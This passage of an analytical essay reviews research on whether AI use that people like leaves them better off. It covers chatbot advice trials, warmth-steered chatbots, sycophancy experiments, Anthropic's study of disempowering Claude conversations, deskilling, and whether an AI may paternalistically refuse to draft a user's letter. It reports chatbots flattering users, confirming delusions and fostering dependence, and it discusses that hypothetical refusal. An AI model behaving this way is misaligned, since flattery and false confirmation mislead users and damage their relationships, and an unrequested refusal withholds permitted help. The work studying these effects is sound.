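Law firms have described the kind of work that is disappearing. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Replace Junior Lawyers. It Will Give Them Better Work*, one firm reports that it has largely automated the review of side letters (separate agreements between investment funds and individual investors) and that its litigators use AI to search hundreds of deposition transcripts for useful quotations. AI helped cut the expected cost of one large project by roughly 70 per cent. The firm is reporting savings it has already seen, but the title's claim that junior lawyers will get better work is a prediction.

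Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis* predicts the opposite, because AI is aimed at the work that has traditionally trained junior lawyers. Employers might not notice, according to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, because the finished work doesn't show the struggle and correction that build expertise. Two analysts can hand in equally good memos even though only one of them has learned how to write the next one. The patent trial is consistent with this concern, since the juniors' drafts improved but their unaided reviews did not. However, it included too few juniors to show that a generation will lack expertise.

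*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models the concern with two cohorts of workers. Like Caosun and Aral's model, it assumes that expertise comes from unassisted practice. The support agents seem to have learned while using AI, which contradicts the strictest form of that assumption.

The same paper cites an experiment on whether people can choose to think for themselves. When AI advice appeared automatically, suspension of judgement fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but they still suspended judgement far less often than people without AI. Almost all of the advice in that experiment was deliberately wrong, so it doesn't show how a junior would treat a normally reliable tool.

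Some lawyers expect that checking AI's work will replace the old apprenticeship. *Is AI eroding the legal apprenticeship*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, quotes one who predicts that constant verification will act on juniors "like a flight simulator" and quickly build their confidence. But a simulator reliably shows trainees when they have crashed, while a junior who misses an error in an AI draft finds out only if a more experienced colleague catches it and explains it. Juniors' confidence is also poor evidence that they have learned, since the Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor wrongly believed it had improved their exam results.

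Employers can also decide to preserve entry-level jobs. According to *The Capability Transfer*, IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do. It moved the job descriptions away from coding and towards work with customers, and one stated aim was to secure a supply of future senior staff. It would take IBM several years to find out whether juniors who start with customers instead of code develop the judgement that senior technical roles require.

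## Does AI use that people like leave them better off?

A junior who learns little from an AI tool may still be right to like it, because skill is only part of what makes a person better off. The GPT-4o episode did not show how users fared in other respects, but several research groups have since run randomised trials that record both what people think of a chatbot and how they are doing days or weeks later. Most of these trials involve personal conversations, such as advice about a relationship, rather than work.

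Approval misleads a developer about wellbeing only if people prefer one system and are later better off with another. Most of the trials found a weaker result, that people preferred one system but the choice made no difference to how they fared. This still matters, because a developer who followed their ratings would do no damage but would be improving something other than wellbeing.

### Advice that people follow

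People who act on a chatbot's advice presumably think well of it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether the advice also does them good. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions differed slightly for each group. A ninth group talked to it about hobbies, so that the researchers could separate the effect of discussing a problem from the way any friendly conversation might cheer a person up.

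Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people in the advice groups said they had followed GPT-4o's suggestions, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, covering mood, anxiety, satisfaction and other matters, into one wellbeing score. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

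The trial is good evidence that one conversation about a problem did no more for people's general wellbeing than one about hobbies, but weaker evidence that the advice was useless. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either group would have fared without one. A general wellbeing score may also miss the benefits the advice was meant to produce. Someone who finally books a medical appointment may be no happier after three weeks but much better off in five years.

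People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better. More reliable evidence of a benefit came from randomly assigning whether GPT-4o had background information about the participant. With that information, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 points higher. However, these participants did no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

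Participants were about as willing to follow GPT-4o's advice when the stakes were higher. More than 60 per cent followed it even where an automated grader judged the stakes to be high. This seems to have done no harm in this trial, since the share of participants whose symptoms of depression or anxiety clearly worsened was similar in every group, at about 6 to 8 per cent. But a filter blocked potentially harmful replies, and without it 22 participants would have seen at least one.

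### A month of daily conversations

One conversation may be too little to help or harm anyone. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

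On average, people were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end of the month. Since the study had no group without a chatbot, a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, so initial loneliness alone doesn't explain this pattern. But the adjustment can't account for events during the month, such as a breakup that left someone lonelier and led them to spend more time with ChatGPT. Use was also fairly light, averaging about five minutes a day overall and under 28 for the most active participant.

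People spent the most time with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Among people who used ChatGPT for equal lengths of time, those with the engaging voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text. This is evidence against the view that products that hold attention are generally bad for people. But comparing people with equal usage undoes some of the randomisation. A text user who uses ChatGPT for six minutes a day is unusually keen, and may differ in other ways from a voice user, for whom six minutes is typical. The advantage of voice also shrank among heavier users.

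Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth using a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed a growing interest in the user. A representative sample of 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

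| Outcome (out of 100 unless stated) | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful, whole month | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
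| Social health after a month | 0.04 standard deviations higher (−0.02 to 0.10) |

A developer who tested these versions in a single session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm ones later, but would still have picked the more enjoyable ones, because the warm versions kept a small lead throughout. The ratings could not have shown whether warmth was good for people. The intervals for its effects on emotional and social health are narrow enough to make a sizeable benefit or harm unlikely.

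Kirk and colleagues are more worried by the rows on sadness and future companionship. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and people with addictions can keep wanting what they no longer enjoy. Kleinberg and colleagues draw a similar distinction between impulsive and considered choices. Over the month, the warm versions became less engaging while people's sadness at the end of conversations grew. Most of that growth came in the last week, though, when participants were about to lose access and a little sadness seems unremarkable.

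The researchers also sorted participants by the direction of their individual trends and found that 23 per cent wanted the AI more while liking it less, though this does not amount to clinical dependence. Some people would show this pattern just because their answers fluctuate, so comparing the randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. When the comparison was between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one, there was about one more for every 11.

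The topic of conversation produced a clearer conflict between liking and benefit. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates. In the first session, the emotional group liked their conversations more than the policy group did, by about 4 points out of 100. But averaged over the month, the emotional group rated their conversations about 4 points less helpful, and at the end their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower. This difference in emotional health is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the policy group did better than about 52 per cent of the emotional group.

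In a parallel trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had only one conversation, at the start of the month. Compared with them, people who discussed politics every weekday had better emotional health, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and people who discussed their feelings were no different. A month of political conversation may therefore have done some good, while a month of emotional conversation may have neither helped nor harmed. The comparison between trials is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to them.

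### Familiarity and personalisation

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to like the cold versions more over the month as they tired of the warm ones. Opinions of a chatbot can therefore change a good deal while the chatbot stays the same. Personalisation, which companies often promote as a way to serve people better, seems to matter less, since letting the model remember earlier conversations had almost no effect in the trial.

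Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied personalisation in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries or showing appreciation. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. Each day, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate with or without personalisation.

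The researchers also tested whether personalisation made people too trusting. Participants listed unusual uses for a household object with help from an AI, which made some impossible suggestions. People with personalised chatbots accepted no more of these than other participants did, and reported no more regret about what they had shared. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when their chatbot had a memory, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate.

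Akbulut and colleagues found possible harm to human relationships. By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the groups, comfort with asking people had fallen since the start. All three groups used AI, so the fall might have happened without it, for instance because people answer differently when they see the same questions again. The comparison between groups is more reliable. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile stayed more comfortable with asking experts than people whose chatbot had no information about them, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a profile of its user seems more like a machine and so less like a replacement for a person. That explanation is a guess, but this form of personalisation may have had a mildly protective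 effect.

The study did not measure wellbeing in general. The nearest thing was people's confidence in their own abilities, which personalisation did not change.

### Flattery and other people

The GPT-4o update made sycophancy notorious, but it is common in other models too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. Some of the requests came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the cases where readers had blamed the poster.

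Two experiments tested how sycophantic replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the readers' verdict. In the second, 800 participants described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

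| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Because this study assigned participants at random, it shows that the flattery itself raised approval. A company that trained a model on these ratings, or on people's intention to return, would reward flattery.

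Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict.

It is harder to say whether this left anyone worse off. People stated their intentions a few minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or whether the friendship survived. The "dependence" in the title likewise refers to trust and a stated wish to return. In the second experiment, nobody established who was at fault, and a person who was in the right may do well to apologise less. In the first experiment, one reply endorsed the user and the other sided with the critics, so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

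Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with that last problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by adding a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They also followed people for longer, a total of three weeks. During that time, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had none. The conversations were about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement was most likely to do harm.

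By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think a chatbot that always seems to understand makes friends look worse by comparison. Their finding that people with the neutral version felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for people with the sycophantic version, supports this.

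In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

Together, these two experiments come close to showing the strong conflict between approval and benefit, because most people preferred the version that left its users less satisfied with their social lives.

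The evidence for that conflict is thin, though. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three of the study's four main outcomes showed no effect. People felt better right after talking to the sycophantic version than the neutral one, but the two versions did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing over the three weeks. People without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly satisfaction ratings compare one chatbot with another and can't show that either is worse than using no AI. In a further test with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did.

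### Conversations that could weaken agency

Trials of this size will miss rare events. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

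Disempowerment is close to a loss of agency, but it concerns what happens on one occasion rather than the person's capacity. Someone who asks an AI to write a public comment on a planning dispute and submits one that misstates their view is disempowered on that occasion, but could still write their own next time. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see things accurately or to act on their values, so someone with satellite navigation is not disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

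A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues graded "disempowerment potential", meaning how far a conversation could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's control over a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, which creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

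One AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help. A stronger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, a user with vague symptoms might fear a rare disease. If Claude points out that many conditions cause those symptoms and recommends a doctor, the grade for distorted beliefs is "none". If it simply confirms the user's diagnosis, the grade is "severe". The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary.

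| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude for moral judgements in general | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

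Each severe form occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Users mostly requested the responses they received, such as by asking whether they were in the wrong or asking Claude to write a message to a partner, and they seldom objected to the answer.

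The rates are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" as agreement with "severe". Small errors also matter more in rare categories. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 77 per 100,000, so if the model wrongly marked 20 harmless conversations in every 100,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the conversations it marked severe. The rates could also be too low, since the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

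Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who reported acting on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048 per cent) and of distorted actions in about 270 (0.018 per cent). The true figures may be higher, because many people who regret a message will never tell the chatbot. Even these cases rest only on what users typed, not on interviews.

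### Why approval of these conversations is hard to interpret

Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations in a different sample of more than 500,000, from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than rated conversations as a whole. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

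The correlation does not show that people approved because Claude took over their judgement. Someone who badly wants reassurance may be more likely both to get it and to give high ratings, and might have rated a franker answer just as highly. The subject of the conversation could also explain the correlation, because people give failing code a thumbs-down at once but can't test a comforting answer in the same way. Sharma and colleagues saw the same pattern within each subject area, which makes this second explanation less likely. People who leave ratings are also unusual, and Anthropic notes that they tend to pick conversations that went notably well or badly.

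Cheng and colleagues' experiments randomly assigned the replies, so they are better evidence than the Claude data that agreement itself raises approval. The Claude data add that highly rated conversations of this kind occur in ordinary use. Neither source measures later harm. A user who has Claude write a difficult message to a sister has handed over a personal decision, but the message may be exactly what the user wanted to say.

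Ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not theirs. Anthropic presents this as a reversal of the earlier pattern, but the researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them, still gave above-average ratings. This result is more telling, because people who don't know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to mark it down.

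Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would reward such replies. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people would favour, and use its scores to train the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and picked the answer scored highest by a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The answers picked this way were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random.

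That counts against a simple version of the causation claim, that any training on human preferences pushes a model towards taking over people's decisions. But it is not very reassuring, because the preference model did not discourage such replies either. Sharma and colleagues did not test a preference model trained only on users' thumbs-up ratings, where the correlation they found would matter most.

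## Which long-run outcomes should count, and who decides?

These trials recorded measurable outcomes, such as exam scores, loneliness and satisfaction with friends. Whether a change in one of them is a loss depends partly on what makes a life go well, and people disagree about that. In an invented case, Ruth has let an AI write all her letters for five years. It answers her bank and her landlord, thanks people for presents, apologises for missed birthdays and consoles bereaved friends. She reads most of the letters before they go out, but she would now struggle to write any but the simplest on her own.

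### If the tool is always there

Ruth has a good defence. Suppose she sends 120 letters a year, and the AI cuts the time each one takes from 30 minutes to 5. Five times a year, an outage or a broken phone forces her to write a letter alone, which now takes her 90 minutes because she is out of practice. She saves about 48 hours on the other 115 letters and loses 5 hours on the five she writes alone, so she is about 43 hours better off. As with the break-even in the two-tool model, the case for giving up the skill is stronger when the tool is reliable. People who make this argument often add that hardly anyone misses long division now that everyone has a calculator.

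The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead made a more ambitious version of the argument in 1911. He held that civilisation advances as the number of important things people can do without thinking grows, because thought is scarce and they should save it for decisive moments. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, contrasts this with a reply by the writer Nicholas Carr, who fears that people who hand over small mental tasks become less able to do large ones. Carr cites an experiment in which people solved a logic puzzle with or without on-screen prompts. Those with prompts were faster at first, but the others later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better after eight months.

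Danaher accepts that such losses are likely but doesn't think they are always bad. He no longer tracks his own spending, because his bank's software does it, and he saves more than before. To make a general case, Carr would have to show that the loss spreads to other abilities or affects one that matters a great deal. Danaher also cites research in which people short of money did worse on reasoning tests. If Ruth is in debt and caring for a parent, letting an AI system write her letters to the bank may restore some of her ability to think.

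Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle, who regarded contemplation as the purpose of human life. AI could give people more time for it, though the essay concedes that they may not use the time that way.

Calculators are a weak precedent for accepting a loss of skill, because pupils who used them mostly kept their skills. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching improved the average pupil's paper-and-pencil skills in every school year except Grade 4 (about age nine), when sustained use appeared to damage basic skills. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, combined 53 later studies and found that pupils who had used calculators did at least as well as others on tests without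 them, although there was too little data to show how long they retained their skills.

Satellite navigation is closer to Ruth's case. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, point out that a calculator does a routine part of a larger problem, whereas a navigation system does most or all of the task. Generative AI can do either, by proofreading a letter or composing it. They cite a review that found that people who relied more on navigation systems knew their surroundings less well, partly because people who are bad at finding their way use the systems more. Many drivers have probably lost some ability, yet few would give up the device, which supports Ruth better than the calculator example does.

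### Could the AI be part of Ruth's mind?

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers a philosophical reason to think that Ruth may not have lost the skill at all. It discusses the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn shapes on the screen just to find out whether they will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, it would seem natural to call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same process should count as thinking when it happens outside the head, an idea now known as the parity principle.

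Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs through the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. Otto wants to visit a museum, finds the address in his notebook and walks there. Inga makes the same trip from memory. Because Otto uses his notebook as Inga uses her memory, they conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Otto could lose the notebook, but Inga's memory also fails her when she is drunk or asleep. Clark and Chalmers require only that the information is generally there when Otto needs it, and they make the same point about a calculator.

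Four features make Otto's notebook a clear case. He rarely acts without consulting it, finds things in it easily, automatically trusts what he finds, and consciously accepted each entry in the past, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last feature is essential. Ruth also consults her AI constantly and easily, and if it stores the names of her friends' children, it may be part of her memory. But a new condolence letter it drafts for her contains sentences she has never thought. To trust them automatically, she would have to stop checking them, which would be unwise because the AI sometimes makes things up.

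These conditions may need revising for newer technology. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) consider them a poor fit for smart homes and classrooms that learn about people and act in the background. An AI that answered Ruth's post without involving her would raise the same problem.

Even if the AI is part of Ruth's mind, it doesn't follow that she is better off. The argument implies that Ruth and the AI can write letters together, much as Perkins's "person-plus" can know what is in a notebook. But Otto might still be glad to have his memory back, and Ruth might be better off if she could also write alone.

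### Failures and checking

Ruth could lose her AI for longer than an outage, because the company that owns it can raise the price, change the model or close her account. Danaher thinks that whether to keep a skill in reserve depends on how likely such a loss is and how much harm it would do, and he considers total disconnection rare. For Ruth, the harm would also depend on how quickly she could relearn the skill.

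People may still need the skill a tool replaced, even if the tool is always available. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants, described how operators of an automated process watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like a beginner when a fault calls for unusual skill. Operators also learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same knowledge.

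Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Bainbridge also anticipated the conflict between reliability and practice that *Managing the Human Fallback* describes, and concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training. One remedy is to let operators run the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or to give them a simulator.

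Some evidence from aviation supports Bainbridge's argument. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The fall in Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate would be a medical example if AI caused it.

People can also miss a machine's mistakes without having lost any skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers. AI made them faster and better at 18 consulting tasks within its abilities, but less likely to solve a problem the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the AI.

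How far Bainbridge's argument applies to Ruth depends on what she has to check. If the AI tells her landlord that she is leaving in May instead of June, she only needs to know her own plans to catch the mistake. A letter to a dying friend is harder to check, because noticing that a graceful paragraph is wrong for this friend takes the same tact Ruth would once have used to write it.

### Moral deskilling

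In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) calls the loss of moral skills "moral deskilling". Vallor follows Aristotle in arguing that people become honest or compassionate through practice, much as they learn a craft. Someone who means well but lacks practice won't know when to tell the truth, to whom, or how much of it to tell. Vallor thinks nobody can be virtuous without this skill, though a person can have it and fail to use it. Vallor's main concern in the paper is that soldiers will lose practice in the ethical use of force as machines take over more of the fighting. Vallor also thinks some skills are valuable in themselves, and that it would be sad if humans could no longer make beautiful and useful things, even if machines made them all for us.

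Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, criticises Vallor's later, 2015 version of the argument, which holds that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in the practice of war. Vallor's model is Hugh Thompson, an American pilot who landed his helicopter between advancing soldiers and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Hovd argues that Thompson's moral judgement probably owed much to his life before the war, including his upbringing in a family that denounced racism, his time as a boy scout and his church. By the same reasoning, Ruth could stay tactful by visiting her friends and talking to them. Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause moral deskilling by changing what institutions can do.

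These arguments are not based on measurements of moral skill. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and mentions 1920s fears that the telephone would ruin people's capacity for moral interaction.

Ruth is most at risk if she always hands the same difficult task, such as apologising, to the AI. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises this worry about whichever skill people routinely delegate first. It offers no sure remedy, because people have good reason to use the tool that saves them the most effort. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) attributes the danger to unstructured delegation, especially when AI takes over evaluation as well as routine work. Ruth would keep more of her judgement if she worked out what she was sorry for and then had the AI word the apology.

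Some objections to Ruth's letters don't concern skill. Danaher mentions the view that a best man shows disrespect if he has someone else write his speech, and a friend might feel the same about an AI's condolences. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), an earlier paper on robots that care for people, Vallor argues that caring also brings moral goods to the person who does it, and that machines could either take these goods away or help to sustain them. Even an excellent writer could miss out on these goods by delegating a single letter.

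### Four ways to score Ruth's case

Philosophers usually divide accounts of wellbeing into those based on pleasure, on satisfied desires and on objective goods. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which instead assesses people's real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value.

| What counts | Ruth's gain | Ruth's loss |
|---|---|---|
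| Pleasure and freedom from suffering | Fewer dreaded tasks and more free time | Only distress she feels, such as panic during an outage |
| Getting what she wants | Her letters go out on time | The skill, if she wants to keep it or would want to if she knew the effect |
| Goods such as friendship and achievement, whether she wants them or not | More regular contact with friends | An ability, even if she never misses it |
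| Real opportunities | She can keep up letters she might otherwise drop | She can't choose to write alone |

Sen illustrates why opportunity matters by comparing someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but the person who fasts could eat. Similarly, if Ruth could write her own letters and preferred not to, she would have a freedom she now lacks, even if the AI sent the same letters. The capability approach also gives a reason to be cautious about her contentment, because people often adjust their wishes to what they can have.

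The capability approach does not always favour unaided skill. If Ruth has dyslexia, the AI may let her correspond for the first time. Its verdict also depends on whether the opportunity that matters is writing a letter or staying in touch. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, including imagination and thought, practical reason, and relationships with others. Sen prefers to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

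Some philosophers go further and argue that people have a duty to develop their abilities. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) finds versions of this duty in Aristotle, Kant, Mill and Molefe, and adds that communities and states must provide the conditions people need to fulfil it, such as education. If these philosophers are right, Ruth could be failing in a duty even though she is happy and has harmed nobody.

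A researcher who chooses an outcome measure therefore takes a position on what is valuable. Neither a mood questionnaire nor a test of unaided writing could show how much Ruth's loss matters.

### May the AI refuse to write the letter?

Suppose the developer thinks Ruth should write some letters herself, so the AI responds to her next request with questions about her friend instead of a draft. This is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for their own good without their consent. Ruth could object that the developer doesn't know she is exhausted, plans to phone her friend tomorrow, and cares more about her garden than her writing.

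The developer could reply that refusing to write a letter isn't force, since Ruth can write it herself or use another product. That reply is weaker if she has few alternatives or has come to depend on the tool for her thinking. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that an institution needs a stronger justification for disrupting a tool that someone actively reasons with, even if the tool only supports their thinking and isn't part of it. The longer Ruth has relied on the AI, the more a sudden refusal would disrupt her life, so if the developer wanted her to practise, it would have been better to start encouraging her five years ago.

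How the developer intervenes also matters. Danaher takes three conditions for autonomous choice from the philosopher Joseph Raz. People must be able to understand the reasons for their choice, have an adequate range of worthwhile options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. An AI that openly offers only an outline reduces Ruth's options, and it manipulates her if it secretly writes worse drafts to make her practise. But an AI that always produces a full draft also affects what she does, so the developer has no neutral design to choose.

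Ruth's consent would remove much of the objection. Danaher quotes David Krakauer, a critic of AI assistants, comparing recommender systems to the lotus in the *Odyssey*. Sailors who eat the lotus no longer want to go home, and Odysseus drags them back to the ship against their will. Later he has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can safely hear the Sirens, and they do what he asked when they ignore his pleas for release. If Ruth asks on Monday for hints only, an AI that gives her only hints on Tuesday is following her instructions. She still needs a way to cancel the arrangement, because by Friday she may have sincerely changed her mind.

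Children's consent carries less weight because they can't yet judge how lacking a skill will affect them, and lacking it may leave them with fewer choices as adults. Kelly and Burkell recommend that teachers delay the use of generative AI for complex tasks until the later years of school. Hembree's Grade 4 result, though it concerned calculators, is a reason to take timing seriously. Nussbaum argues that adults should be free to leave a capability unused, while children may have to exercise theirs to develop it. Parents and schools have a better claim than a software company to decide when children must do so.

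Respecting users' choices wouldn't let a company avoid these disputes, because it would have to decide whether to follow Ruth's request today, the preference she would express after a year, or what she would choose if she knew how her writing had changed. To tell these apart, it would need to measure what she understands and whether she later has regrets. The Turkish pupils who had practised with GPT Base, for example, didn't realise that they had learned less. A company that wanted to promote flourishing would need to measure things such as skill and friendship, and decide how to weigh them. Training on thumbs-up ratings is also a decision about value, because it counts only people's approval at the time.

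### When a lost skill counts as a cost

Danaher's own rule is to avoid AI help when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight. This rule could miss a dull skill that prevents an accident, such as an operator's ability to stabilise a plant. A broader test would count a lost skill as a cost if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

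1. Is the person likely to need the skill when the tool is missing or wrong, in a situation where failure matters?
2. Does practising it maintain other abilities that the person needs, such as moral judgement?
3. Would the person want to keep it for its own sake if they knew the likely effect of using the tool?
4. Do other people depend on the person having it?

A yes doesn't mean that the person should give up the tool, since its benefits may outweigh the loss. Researchers can help establish how often people need a skill, what else it supports and who depends on it. Ruth should decide whether the skill is worth keeping for its own sake, or parents and teachers should decide for a child. Someone who believes in objective goods might count the loss even if Ruth, fully informed, did not care about it. The test leaves out that loss because adults have a strong claim to decide such things about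 their own lives.

On this test, losing the ability to write to her bank probably doesn't harm Ruth, provided she can still tell whether the letters are accurate and doesn't miss writing them. Losing the ability to apologise or console someone probably does, because she will also need it in person. If she were a solicitor whose clients relied on her to catch mistakes in AI-drafted letters, losing the ability to write even routine ones could be harmful too.

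## How can effects that take months be measured?

Ruth can weigh the loss of a skill only if she notices it, and she won't see it in her letters because the AI writes them. The insurance office has the same problem with its trainees. It could find out what they can still do without the tool by using records it already keeps or, at the extreme, by withholding the tool from some of them for years.

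### Existing records and outages

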